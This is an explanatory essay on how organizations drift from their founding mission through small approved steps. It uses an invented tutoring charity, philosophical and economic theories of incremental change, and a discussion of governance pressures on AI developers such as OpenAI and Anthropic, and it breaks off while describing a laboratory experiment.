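# How organizations drift from their mission through small approved changes, and how AI developers might catch it

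## What gradual mission drift is and how it can be traced

Mission drift is the gradual movement of an organization's conduct away from its stated purpose over several decisions. The term is used mostly in research on charities and businesses with social aims. Legrand and Forgues (2026) observe in *The Cost of Values* that people rarely question the morals of such businesses so long as they avoid drift. Political parties and public agencies can drift too. The subject has also come up for AI developers, because several of them began with unusual promises about the public good.

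An invented example shows the pattern. In 2004, three teachers start a charity that tutors children after school. They write in its charter that it will turn no child away because the family cannot pay. At their first meeting, they also vote down a proposal to charge fees, reasoning that paying families would eventually crowd out the rest. The charity then makes five changes, each with an approval and a reason.

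| Year | Step | Who approved it | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Families who can afford it pay a small fee | The board | A city grant has ended |
| 2011 | The charity sells daytime tutoring to private schools | The board | The surplus will pay for free places |
| 2014 | The most experienced tutors move to the paid classes | The director, under powers the board gave her | The schools are complaining about quality |
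| 2017 | Free places fall to a tenth of the total | The finance committee | The budget has to balance |
| 2020 | An investor-owned company buys the tutoring business, and the charity keeps the price as a scholarship fund | The board; the state attorney general does not object | The company has the money to expand |

By the end, children whose families cannot pay go on a waiting list. Nobody on the board ever voted for a waiting list.

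The promise in the charter is the baseline, the dated founding text or commitment to which one compares later conduct. Each row of the table is a step, meaning one dated decision, with the body that approved it and the reason it gave at the time. The 2008 fee and the 2011 school contracts were commercial pivots, which are changes in what an organization sells or who pays for it. Neither changed the charity's legal form. The 2020 sale was a conversion, a legal change by which a nonprofit or a mutual (a company owned by its customers or members, such as a mutual insurer) becomes an investor-owned company or hands its business to one. An organization can convert without its customers noticing.

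### The legal forms

A nonprofit may charge for its services and end the year with a surplus. It has no owners to pay that surplus to, so whatever it earns has to go back into its work. A charity is a nonprofit whose purpose legally counts as a public good, such as education or the relief of poverty.

A charity has no owners to supervise its board. Shareholders who think directors are betraying a company can sue them or sell their shares. The children on the waiting list have no shares to sell, and American courts seldom let a charity's beneficiaries sue its board. The state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, acts in their place. The attorney general can demand records and sue directors for misusing charitable assets. Many states also require charities to notify the attorney general before completing a large sale.

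A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose stated in its charter. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over how the directors balance the two. The attorney general's special authority over charities does not cover these companies. If the buyer in 2020 had been a public benefit corporation with the teachers' promise copied into its charter, the wording would have survived the sale, but different people would have been able to enforce it.

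### Tracing the steps

Tracing drift starts with a baseline, which should be a dated text that the founders adopted together. Organizations rewrite their mission statements, so a comparison with the current version can show no drift simply because someone changed the statement to fit current practice. The baseline also has to be specific enough that readers can tell when the organization has violated it. For example, it is much easier to tell when a charity has broken a promise to "turn no child away because the family cannot pay" than a promise to help children flourish.

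The next step is to list the decisions by date, including those that moved back toward the baseline or in no particular direction. Otherwise, someone who already knows the outcome can pick five decisions out of five hundred and make them look like a steady drift. If the charity also opened two free centres in 2012, the table should include them, even though they run against the trend.

The next step is to record who approved each change and why, using documents from the time such as minutes, memos and filings. Memoirs are a poor substitute. David Lilienthal, an early director of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), wrote a celebrated book about the federal agency, which has run dams and sold electricity in the American South since 1933. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* describes him as an unreliable guide to why the TVA succeeded, because he presented its "self-serving compromises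 as visionary ideals". Someone who relied on his book to explain the agency's decisions would mistake those compromises for principled choices.

The last test is whether the founders had rejected the result. This is narrower than asking whether they would have disliked it, which would mean guessing about people who may be dead or may have changed their minds. The test requires a document, such as a record of a vote, a prohibition in the charter, or a letter turning down an offer. The tutoring charity has one, since its teachers voted against fees and gave the reason that later proved right. Many organizations have no such document, and for them a trace can measure how far conduct has moved but can't show that the founders had rejected the result.

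### Four readings of one record

A complete table still leaves open what happened. The charity's five rows fit at least four accounts.

In the strict sense, drift means that nobody chose the end state. Each body compared a proposal with the situation it had inherited, found the change small and the reason good, and left its successors a slightly different charity. Evidence for drift includes minutes that don't mention the charter, reasons that each address a local problem, and turnover on the board between steps. The case is stronger if later steps depended on earlier ones, as the 2017 cut in free places depended on the paying schools of 2011. If the 2008 board members see the waiting list and swear they would have voted against it, that is also evidence, though people tend to judge their past selves generously.

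The board may instead have adapted sensibly, keeping the purpose and changing the means. The city grant had gone, and if the charity had kept refusing fees, it might have closed in 2009 and tutored nobody. Investigators can rarely know what would have happened otherwise, but they can look at how similar charities fared when they refused to charge, count the poor children on the rolls before and after the change, and check that the outside pressure came before the step it is supposed to explain. A board that reopened the charter, weighed the change against it and wrote down why the purpose survived has left far better evidence of adaptation than a board that never raised the matter.

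A director who had wanted to run a business all along could have produced the same five rows. Documents from before the first step would settle whether she planned the change, such as a business plan, a letter to a prospective buyer, or a private record of reasons that differ from those she gave the board. Steps just below the size that requires consent from a regulator or the members also suggest a plan. Personal gain from the sale is weaker evidence, because people can also profit from a sale they never planned. A plan may have existed even if the archive doesn't contain one.

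Finally, the first four rows may be noise, and the charity may have changed once, openly, in 2020. Measuring each step against the baseline, instead of against the row above it, shows whether one step covers most of the distance. The single-change explanation fails here because by 2017 nine in ten places already went to people who paid. If every place had been free until the sale, and the board had announced and voted on giving up open admission, "drift" would be the wrong word, even if the founders hated the result.

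One reading can also fit the early part of a record and another the later part. For example, a director who notices in 2014 that the charity has already moved halfway to a different mission may start to plan the rest of the change.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Political Parties*, the sociologist Michels (1911) studied socialist parties and trade unions, whose purpose was to give workers control over their own affairs. At first, their leaders acted on the members' instructions. One league of Italian farm workers, for example, let its representative open wage talks only with written authority signed by every member. As membership grew, the work became too specialized for that, and control passed to salaried officials and committees without any special change in the rules. Michels concluded that organization leads to oligarchy.

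In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) described the displacement of goals, in which officials follow rules as a means until following them becomes the end. His example was Bernt Balchen, Admiral Byrd's pilot over the South Pole, who could not get American citizenship papers because the expedition had interrupted his five years of residence. A list of approved changes would miss this kind of drift, because the rule never changes.

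Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), whose managers won local support by bringing established farm interests into its decisions, a practice he called cooptation. In *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Selznick, 2015), a talk that looked back on his book on the TVA after fifty years, he still warned that cooptation can compromise too many of an organization's goals.

### Drift in the eyes of outsiders

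Management scholars took up the phrase "mission drift" much later, mostly for microfinance lenders, which set out to make small loans to poor people. Some moved toward wealthier clients by making larger loans, and in 2011 Muhammad Yunus, the Nobel peace laureate, publicly accused several lenders of drifting. In *Anchors Aweigh*, Grimes, Williams and Zhao (2019) tried to build a theory covering organizations of every kind. They define mission drift as a perceived gap between what an organization does and its image, meaning outsiders' view of what is central and distinctive about it.

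Grimes and colleagues begin with competing values. Funders, customers, regulators and staff want different things, and what they want keeps changing, so the organization starts to act in ways that break with its past pattern. The new actions tend to be coordinated if leaders pay close attention to these pressures; otherwise members improvise separately. Whether the change reaches the core of the business, meaning whom it serves and what it offers them, depends on how much freedom leaders have over money. The proposed relation is U-shaped. Poor organizations change their core because funders push them, and rich ones because spare cash tempts them, while those with about as much as they need make only peripheral changes.

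Outsiders then judge separately whether the change is authentic (true to the organization as they knew it) and whether it is responsive (suited to a changed environment). Coordinated change looks deliberate, and so less like a betrayal, while change to the core looks more responsive than tinkering. Some drift is therefore useful. When Google went into robotics and biotechnology, far from its mission of organizing the world's information, audiences took this as a natural extension. In contrast, the clothing firm Liz Claiborne responded to the arrival of casual office dress with piecemeal initiatives, and its performance declined.

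Grimes and colleagues illustrated these propositions but did not test them. Their examples are mostly famous companies whose fate was already known. The example closest to gradual drift is Plowman and colleagues' study of a single church, where small decisions amplified one another until the church had changed radically.

The theory is also hard to use for finding slow drift. If drift lies in outsiders' perception, a series of small steps that nobody notices is not yet drift, and Grimes and colleagues grant that changes at the edges may pass unnoticed. They also expect an organization accused of drift to work on its image first, by playing the change down, justifying it, or restating its identity in broader terms, and to alter its governance only if that fails. Tesla Motors became Tesla as it moved into batteries. Facebook, under criticism over privacy and elections, replaced its talk of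 making the world "more open and connected" with a new mission statement about building community. A broader identity narrows the perceived gap without any change in conduct, which is the practical argument for keeping a dated baseline.

### Whose mission?

Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, objected that the theory treats a mission as one purpose that everybody understands and accepts, when almost all organizations pursue several. They distinguish organizations with a single mission from those that keep several missions in different units and those that try to merge them. When different units have different missions, the same change can be on-mission for one audience and drift for another. An organization that merges its missions may have no clear reference point for judging drift. For example, a nanotechnology start-up that does more basic research might be neglecting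 its products or investing in them.

Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also dispute the causes of drift. They argue that competing values can keep an organization with several missions from drifting, because each goal has a group that will defend it. They doubt that audiences forgive a deliberate departure more readily than an accidental one, and cite research that suggests the opposite. They also object that a theory that allows for deliberate, coordinated drift blurs the line between drift and ordinary strategic change, since earlier scholars used "drift" for something slow and unintended that people often recognize only afterwards. They seem right on this last point, because without that line, the charity's first possible history, in which nobody chose the outcome, would count as the same thing as its third, in which the director chose it from the start.

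In *Beyond Hybridity* (January 2020), Grimes, Williams and Zhao replied that their 2019 article had already dealt with the main criticism and had moved past their critics' assumptions about organizations with several purposes. Their reply has some merit, since the article describes many organizations in internal conflict, such as Ford, where the finance staff's values kept the engineers' inventions out of the cars. But the article still measures drift against an image that forms as outsiders' expectations converge, and the critics' hard cases are those in which expectations never converge. Drift can be traced in such cases by giving each purpose its own baseline. A teaching hospital may have kept its promise on patient care but abandoned its promise on training, and a single verdict would hide that.

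Drift is harder to trace when the founders disagreed, because the last test of a trace assumes that they had a common view to violate. According to Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA*, the TVA embodied two ideas at its birth, one of which was simply to use a hydroelectric dam left over from the First World War. "Deep-rooted philosophical disagreements" about the agency's scope and purpose later threatened its existence. If the agency had only generated power, one camp would have thought it faithful to its mission and the other would have thought it had drifted. Founders often sign a vague text because it lets each of them keep a private interpretation. The differences emerge years later, when there is money or power to divide, as happened among the founders of OpenAI.

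A joint act, such as a vote or an agreed clause, should therefore outweigh what any one founder wrote in a letter. Where only letters exist, it is more honest to run the test for each founder and report both answers. Disagreement between founders can also change which reading of the record is most plausible. Suppose one of the three teachers had wanted fees in 2004, lost the vote two to one, and chaired the board by 2008. The result would still count as one the founders had refused, because the charity did reject fees, but the five steps would look much more like a plan.

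## Theory: why acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result

The tutoring charity's board, director and finance committee approved five changes in twelve years, and the result was a waiting list that none of them had proposed. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have described several ways this can happen, and each calls for a different remedy. For example, a yearly vote on how far the charity has moved from its mission would help a board that had never considered the changes together, but it would do little for a board whose members had gradually changed their minds.

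Most of these arguments concern shoppers, voters, or one person making choices over time. Applying them to a board takes an extra step, which sometimes fails.

### Nobody votes on the total

Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) describes a passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. It was the only reliable way into town, since it ran year-round in all weather. It was also slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The line earned too little to continue and closed in May 1959, to the dismay of its commuters.

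Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, drew from this the idea of his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". A traveller who drives on a sunny Tuesday is choosing only how to travel that day, not whether there should be trains in January, and her one fare wouldn't decide that anyway. The railway has to make a single large decision for years ahead, based only on the sum of these small ones. Kahn argued that a hundred consumers who each pick the same option might have voted against the combined result if asked.

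The argument assumes that today's choices affect which options will exist later, and that each person can reasonably ignore the effect of her own choice. It also assumes that people value having an option, such as a train they could take in a snowstorm, but never get a chance to pay for it. Kahn proposed asking each resident what she would pledge every year to keep the trains, and comparing that with what she actually spent on tickets. If the pledge is larger, the closure was to that extent a market failure. His evidence that the pledges would have been larger was introspection. The residents might equally have decided that keeping the railway wasn't worth the money. Their dismay doesn't settle the matter, because they could regret the closure without having to pay to prevent it.

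In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, the environmental scientist William Odum (1982) applied the idea to land. He pointed out that Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshes between 1950 and 1970, though nobody had planned it. The marshes were lost in hundreds of small tracts, and Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to preserve them if asked. Around the Everglades in Florida, people added canals, roads, retirement villages and wells one at a time. None of them chose to cut the flow of water into the national park or to feed the unnaturally hot fires that followed.

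Unlike Ithaca's travellers, a board is a single body that meets regularly and can put the whole question on its agenda at any time. Kahn's argument therefore applies to an organization mainly when different people take the steps. In the charity's case, the director moved the best tutors in 2014 and the finance committee cut the free places in 2017. Each decision was small, and neither the director nor the committee had the authority to decide what kind of organization the charity should be.

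The remedy is to give some body authority over all the steps and require it to vote on their total. This takes a cumulative review, which compares the present state with the baseline and counts every change since, because a per-step review compares a proposal only with the state just before it. Odum wanted something similar for land, with stronger agencies at the upper levels of government, but he saw that such agencies get caught in red tape and leave the decisions to the lower levels by default. Boards can do the same when they receive a committee's report at the end of a long meeting and approve it without discussion.

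### A reward for every notch

A person acting alone can consider every step carefully and still reach a result he hates. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may try out the settings and compare them. The dial then returns to where it was, and he either stays there or moves up one notch. Each notch earns him $10,000, and he can never go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every week the next notch seems worth taking. At setting 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would return all $10 million to be rid of the device.

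The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes his preferences as a loop. He prefers each setting to the one below it, all the way up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. He therefore can't rank the settings from best to worst, and if he follows his preference between each pair of neighbours, he ends at 1,000, which he finds unacceptable.

The puzzle assumes that the man knows all the relevant facts and wants the same things throughout, that each step is too small to notice, and that he can't turn back. The charity comes close to this when it turns free places into paid ones a few at a time. One more paid place brings in money and makes no difference that a visitor would see.

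Quinn's solution was for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point at the start, say setting 300, and stop when he gets there. The next notch will still look attractive, but he knew it would when he made the plan. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) quotes Quinn's principle that "a reasonable strategy that correctly anticipated all facts" still binds, so only new information justifies changing it. On this view, the charity's board should have set a maximum share of paid places in 2008, and a later board should have raised it only because of something the 2008 board had failed to foresee. A tight budget in 2017 would hardly justify raising it, since charities can foresee tight budgets.

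The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou defends a different solution in her book *Choosing Well*. She accepts that the man's loop of preferences can be reasonable, but adds a second ranking, of categories. Budolfson (2024) explains in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* that some stretch of the dial is fantastic and another is terrible, and the man can rank those categories even though he can't rank the settings. Rationality then requires him to stop somewhere in the best category available, although he will always prefer the next notch to the one he stops at. This requires less agreement from a board than Quinn's plan does, because the trustees needn't settle the exact number of paid places that is one too many. They need to describe the states they regard as good and bad, and to stop while they are still in a good one.

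White objects that planning solutions can't explain what is wrong with a man who never made a plan. Such a man might wrongly trust himself to stop before the pain gets bad, and reach 1,000. He has broken no resolution, yet he has clearly gone wrong. The usual reply is that his mistake was failing to plan. But another man who fails to plan might happen to stop in time and avoid the serious error, so the error must lie elsewhere. White judges the man's choices against the plans it would have been reasonable for him to adopt, whether or not he adopted one.

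This objection is a serious one for organizations, because many never set a limit. White's standard would allow an investigator to fault them. But the investigator, already knowing the outcome, would have to work out what a reasonable plan would have been, and that judgment is much weaker evidence than a dated promise.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman locate the error in the whole pattern of choices. The goal of a fairly painless life is vague, and no particular notch defeats it, so no single choice has to be irrational even though the series is. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives their example of someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. No single extra second makes the memo late, but enough of them do. If they are right, an inquiry into the charity may find no single bad decision even though the board failed.

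The strongest challenge comes from philosophers who deny that every notch leaves the man better off. Budolfson sets out their argument using the kind of reasoning economists apply to pollution. The first $10,000 matters much more to the man than the nine-hundredth, while each notch adds about the same amount of pain. At some point the next payment must therefore be worth less to him than avoiding the added pain, and from there on he loses by turning the dial, whether or not he can feel the increase.

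Suppose each notch lowers the man's wellbeing by one unit, and the nth payment raises it by 100/n units, so the first payment is worth 100 units, the second 50 and the third about 33. He gains from each of the first 99 notches and breaks even on the 100th. The 101st leaves him worse off by about a hundredth of a unit, too little to notice. By the 200th he is losing half a unit a week. Shortly after the 700th, his losses outweigh his gains, and he would have been better off refusing the device.

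These numbers also show a gap in cumulative review. If the man compares himself each week only with how he was at setting 0, he will find himself better off for about 600 notches after he should have stopped. He would do better to compare himself with the best point he has passed. A charity could do the same by asking in which year it taught the largest number of poor children well.

Budolfson doubts that any of this advice would help a real self-torturer. At the start the man hasn't lived with the pain or the money, so he can't know his best setting, and he won't recognize it when he reaches it. An organization has one advantage over him, because it can count changes it doesn't notice. A fall of three free places in a year may look like chance, but the numbers from 2008 to 2017, side by side, wouldn't. Where an organization has kept such numbers, the philosophers who deny the paradox have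 a better case than Quinn, because the harmful steps exist and someone can find them.

### Each step changes the judge

The self-torturer wants the same things at setting 900 as he did at the start. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a case in which the steps change what the chooser wants. Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He then accepts a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity.

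The original Gandhi might think it safe to take five pills and then stop. But after five pills he has only 95% of his original pacifism, and he minds losing more of it a little less. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with a version 5% more murderous than himself, he never stops taking pills.

A cumulative review doesn't help here if Gandhi conducts it, because at 70% he can measure exactly how far he has moved from the baseline but isn't troubled by the distance.

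Alexander's remedy is a Schelling point, which he describes as an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he doubted his own oath, he could leave his most treasured possessions with a friend and tell the friend to destroy them all if he took a sixth. The friend matters because the 95% Gandhi would like to swear a new oath, with the line at 90%. A limit that a board can amend by an ordinary vote has the same weakness as the oath without the friend.

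The line also has to stand out, and someone has to draw it early. Alexander's other example is an evening spent on the computer game *Civilization*. At midnight, ten more minutes always seem worth it, and they still do at ten past. A player who decides early in the evening to stop at midnight can tell himself that the real alternative is playing all night. By 12:01 midnight has passed, and 12:10 is a much less natural place to stop.

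An organization's judgment of what is acceptable can change even if nobody's opinions do, because people leave. Alexander imagines a country with 51 small religions, each with 1% of the population, and 49% who are atheists and hate religion. Together the religious groups can block any ban. If they let the government ban three of them, 48% remain against 49%, and the atheists can ban the rest. Similarly, if the trustees most attached to a charter resign over the first change, the second meets less opposition. The charity's turnover between 2008 and 2020 could have had this effect without anyone becoming greedier.

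The difficulty with the argument is that learning looks much the same as drift from outside. Suppose the trustees of 2014 cared less about free places because they had evidence that the free classes weren't helping anyone. The founders would have thought the board no longer shared their values, when it did share them and knew more. The reasons in the minutes are the best guide. A board that has learned something will usually cite a fact about the children, while a board that has got used to its situation tends to cite what the charity already does. Some fixed lines will also stop good changes, and a founder who draws one accepts this because he doesn't trust his successors to tell learning from drift.

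### Majority votes that go in a circle

A board can also move to a result that every member dislikes while all of them keep their opinions and vote honestly. Suppose the charity has three trustees and four possible policies:

- x: free tutoring all year
- y: free tutoring all year except the summer term
- a: free tutoring only for pupils about to take exams
- b: a free sports club instead of tutoring

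The trustees rank them as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee 1 | x | y | b | a |
| Trustee 2 | a | x | y | b |
| Trustee 3 | b | a | x | y |

The charity starts at x. Someone proposes a, and trustees 2 and 3 vote for it. Someone then proposes b, and trustees 1 and 3 vote for it. Finally someone proposes y, and trustees 1 and 2 vote for it. The charity now offers tutoring all year except the summer term, though all three trustees prefer x.

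Each trustee lost exactly one vote, and a different pair won each time, so the question of what "the majority" wanted has no answer. According to *Complexities of Majority Voting*, a unique majority and minority are guaranteed to exist only when there is a single issue with exactly two options.

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey analysed such votes using a model in which policies vary along at least two dimensions, such as the number of free places and the tutors' pay, and each voter prefers whichever policy is closer to their ideal. He proved that a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, even one far from everybody's ideal, unless the voters' ideals happen to balance around a centre in a very exact way. A chair who controls the order of proposals could therefore choose the final policy.

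McKelvey's theorem concerns what is possible, and real boards have several protections. One is foresight. If the three trustees knew which proposals were coming, trustee 3 would see that voting for b leads to y, the policy he likes least, so he would vote to keep a, and the charity would stay at a. Another is that all three trustees would vote to return to x, so the bad result lasts only if something prevents that vote. The chair might refuse to reopen the question, or the charity might have dismissed its summer tutors.

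Votes can go in a circle only if the dispute also has more than one dimension. If the trustees disagree only about how many places should be free, and each prefers numbers nearer to his own favourite, the middle trustee's favourite beats every alternative and the votes can't go in a circle. Many disputes about drift, which set mission against money, may be of this kind. In those cases, if the board's position shifts, its members or their views must have changed.

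Cumulative review works well against cycles. Suppose the charity's rules required each new policy to beat both the current policy and the founding policy, x. Policy a would pass, since it beats x by two votes to one. Policy b would fail, because trustees 1 and 2 prefer x to it. The charity would stop at a and never reach y. Requiring a two-thirds majority for each step would not have prevented the move to y, since every step had one.

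The minutes of a board that moved this way should show a different group winning each time. If the same trustees won every vote, something else explains the change.

### An early step makes a later one cheaper

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh looked for the concrete ways in which one decision makes a later one more likely. He considered a person who likes step A, hates step B, and has to decide whether to support A when other people will decide about B. In a footnote, he set aside Gandhi's problem, in which a person fears that he himself will come to support B.

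Volokh's clearest example concerns street cameras. Step A puts cameras on lamp posts, and police recycle the tapes every day. Step B adds face-recognition software and a permanent archive. Volokh supposes that 20% of the public oppose cameras altogether, 20% want A and no more, and 60% would like B. He also supposes that three in ten of those who like cameras think they cost too much.

| View | Share of the public | Share willing to pay for cameras |
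|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | 0% |
| Cameras only (A) | 20% | 14% |
| Cameras with face recognition and archive (B) | 60% | 42% |

If someone proposes B at the start, it gets 42% and fails. A passes with 56%, because the people who want B prefer A to nothing. A few years later the cameras are up and paid for, so the cost no longer puts anyone off, and B passes with 60% even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. By supporting A, the people who wanted to stop there helped bring about B, the result they most wanted to avoid.

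The mechanism depends on voters who dislike the halfway position, A. In Volokh's example, some people would rather have no cameras than pay for them, but want full use of any cameras that are installed. Without such people, those who prefer A can side with supporters of full use to get there, then with opponents of cameras to stay there.

An early step can make a later one easier in ways other than saving money. A government that runs a small programme learns how to avoid mistakes in a large one. A step can also remove a legal obstacle. If a state registers guns and later bans them, the register may give police grounds they would otherwise lack to search the owners' homes. Volokh notes that confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but admits that nobody can be sure the registers helped to cause it.

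The charity's contracts with private schools in 2011 could have worked this way. The charity had to have a price list, a person to send invoices, and tutors who were free during the day. Taking on more paying pupils in later years then cost very little, so even a trustee who had opposed the contracts as a waste of effort might reasonably want to benefit from them.

Volokh suggests two protections for people who want A without B. A constitutional right can rule B out, or the government can deliberately make B expensive, for example by buying cameras that don't work with face recognition software. He adds that a firm barrier against B can make A easier to pass, because people who feared B no longer have a reason to oppose A. In the charity's case, a charter rule that two places in three must be free might have made the 2008 fee less controversial. Trustees could also make it easier to go back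 by signing school contracts that end after a year.

### Small changes get little scrutiny

Volokh also describes a simpler mechanism that he calls small change tolerance. His example is a ban on .50-caliber rifles. These rifles are rare, few people know anyone who owns one, and nobody expects the ban to have much effect on crime. Most people wouldn't study the proposal, and Volokh thinks this is reasonable, since their time is limited and larger questions deserve it more. Some will follow the politicians or newspapers they usually trust. Others dislike the ban but keep quiet, because fighting over something so minor would make them look like extremists.

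These habits help a committed minority, which can win a long series of small changes if the majority who oppose the changes never think any one of them is worth fighting. Journalists make this worse by preferring new stories to further coverage of old ones.

Judges do something similar with precedents. If earlier courts have imposed liability in four closely spaced situations, a judge may quickly accept that liability covers everything between them. Judges examine a single precedent far from the others more closely. Volokh attributes this to their limited time, which they spend on unusual cases. A finance committee with forty agenda items may likewise approve a cut of a few free places with little scrutiny if last year's cut was about the same size.

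The argument assumes that people give each change as much attention as its size deserves, and that nobody is responsible for adding the changes up. It also allows that the few people who propose a series of small changes may be following a strategy, even if the series looks like drift to most of the people who let it through. Volokh quotes Barbara Fass, then mayor of Stockton, California, who told a television interviewer that gun control "does have to go one step at a time". Opponents feared that people would notice only after the law had gone further than they wanted.

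Volokh proposes a presumption against even small changes in areas that people want to protect, which supporters can overcome by showing that a change would bring great benefits. The charity's board might apply this to anything that affects who gets a free place, and let the director decide about furniture. The drawback, which Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency, is that people will reject some steps that nearly everyone thinks are good, because enough of them fear what would come next. For example, if the charity had refused all fees in 2008, it might have closed.

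The strength of the effect is still an empirical question. Volokh grants that a series of small changes may sometimes provoke more opposition in total than one large change would. His numbers are invented, and he writes about legislatures, voters and courts. He says much of his analysis may also apply to administrative and executive decisions, but he didn't examine those closely. Unlike voters, charity trustees have a legal duty to pay attention, though many are unpaid and busy.

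### What pushes the steps in one direction

Inattention and circular votes could move an organization in any direction, but all five of the charity's steps went toward people who could pay. Its money problems explain some of that, and so does another of Volokh's mechanisms, in which a step creates a group that wants the next one. He argues that if Congress allowed marijuana sales but banned marijuana advertising, a large industry would come into the open and lobby to end the ban. The charity's private schools were such a group. They weren't customers before 2011, and by 2014 their complaints were the reason for moving the best tutors.

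The best-known account of steady pressure on companies is "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 survey of AI and the law, summarizes their model and applies it to two AI developers.

In Hart and Zingales's model, shareholders care about the harm a company does, but only as far as they feel responsible for it. A bidder offers to buy the company at a premium because running it in a "dirty" way would make more profit. A shareholder with 100 shares, for example, would get an extra $5 for each. She would give up $2,000 to keep the local river clean, so if the decision were hers alone, she would turn down the $500. But her shares have perhaps one chance in ten thousand of deciding the outcome, so she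 weighs only 20 cents for the river against the $500, and sells. Much as Ithaca lost its trains, the bidder wins if everyone reasons as she does, even though most shareholders wanted the company to stay clean.

Directors can foresee this, so to keep control they adopt the dirty strategy before a bidder arrives. Hart and Zingales add that the pressure exists even without a bidder, because directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximize share value.

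The model assumes a public company with many small shareholders, none of whom can change the result alone. Its remedies reduce shareholders' power. A founder can write the social commitment into the charter, issue shares with unequal votes, or set up a board like that of a charitable foundation, so that the directors no longer have to fear a sale of the company.

### Staff and suppliers with a stake in profits

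OpenAI and Anthropic both followed this advice. A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and Anthropic became a public benefit corporation with a trust designed to elect most of its directors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that such defences guard against the wrong people. Neither company had many small shareholders to fear when it built them, but both paid their staff partly in equity (a share of future profits) and raised money from the large technology companies that supply their computing power.

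The chapter's name for such people and companies is "superstakeholders". Like shareholders, they want the company's value to grow, but unlike ordinary shareholders, they can stop the company from working by leaving. It is easy to replace a shareholder who sells, but hard to replace a research team that resigns together or a supplier of computing power on the scale these companies need. A board's protections against shareholder votes, lawsuits and takeovers don't protect it from a mass resignation.

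The argument assumes that staff and suppliers hold large stakes, that the company depends on them, that they put profit above the mission when the two conflict, and that nobody with other aims has comparable power. The evidence on these points differs between the two companies.

The first two assumptions fit OpenAI well. A share sale in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, and let employees turn some of their equity into cash. Sam Altman, the chief executive, once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. When the board fired him in November 2023, staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and he returned within days.

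The employees' motive is much less certain. They stood to lose a great deal of money, since investors were backing out of deals to buy their shares. But they may also have been loyal to Altman or angry at a board that had surprised them, and either feeling would have produced the same threat to resign. The chapter presents its account of the episode as speculation. Because the episode is a single crisis, it also can't show who pushed for the smaller commercial steps that came before. It is better evidence that staff and suppliers can block a board that tries to turn back.

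The argument is weaker for Anthropic. The conditions are similar, since its employees hold equity and Google and Amazon have invested very large sums. But the chapter contains no case in which staff or suppliers pushed Anthropic away from its stated purpose, and its claim that Anthropic will probably drift is a prediction based on the company's structure.

Two differences could make that prediction wrong. Anthropic had the backing of two big technology companies that compete with each other, so neither had quite as much power over it as Microsoft had over OpenAI. Its founders also left OpenAI and committed to safety when they started the company. If many employees joined because of that commitment, they could threaten to leave in order to defend it. The chapter assumes that equity determines what employees want, but offers no evidence on whether this is true at Anthropic. Still, nothing about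 the trust would prevent a walkout over a decision that cost employees money, so the chapter's argument applies in full to such decisions at Anthropic.

The claim that superstakeholders press as hard as shareholders therefore has only partial support at OpenAI and is untested at Anthropic. Dated records could test it at both. Minutes showing that a board approved a commercial step because staff would otherwise leave, or because a supplier demanded it, would support the claim. Evidence that employees had threatened to leave in order to stop a profitable product would count against it. If either company sells shares to the public, it will also face the dispersed shareholders of Hart and Zingales's model, and it will be harder to tell which group is applying the pressure.

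The remedies in the chapter change what staff and suppliers own. A company could grant shares and set their number after three years, based on whether it has met its safety goals. But someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted would be a poor choice, so the chapter favours an outside referee. Three years is also too short if the harm from today's research appears in twenty, and few people would accept a job that made them wait twenty years to be paid.

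A company could also borrow money and pay people in cash. The chapter describes bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Both would make drift expensive for everyone who holds equity. But both would need lenders willing to accept a poor return for the sake of the mission, and OpenAI has justified its move toward a for-profit structure by saying that donations and capped profits couldn't cover its costs.

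## Laboratory experiments: do people accept in small steps what they would refuse at once?

Volokh's small-change tolerance implies that people accept, one at a time, changes they would oppose if they faced the total. Psychologists have tested a similar idea in the laboratory by leading one group to a dubious end point in small steps and another group to the same point in a single jump, then counting how many people in each group go along with it. Most of these experiments involve cheating for small sums of money, which is a poor model of a change of mission but lets researchers know what an honest answer would have been.

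### Approving a rising estimate

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), Gino and Bazerman showed people photographs of jars of pennies, each with someone's estimate of the money inside. Participants could reject an estimate or sign a statement that it was accurate to within 10%. Every jar held about $10. One group saw estimates of about $10 for ten rounds, then $14 in the eleventh. The other group's estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups saw the same inflated estimates from round 11 to round 16.

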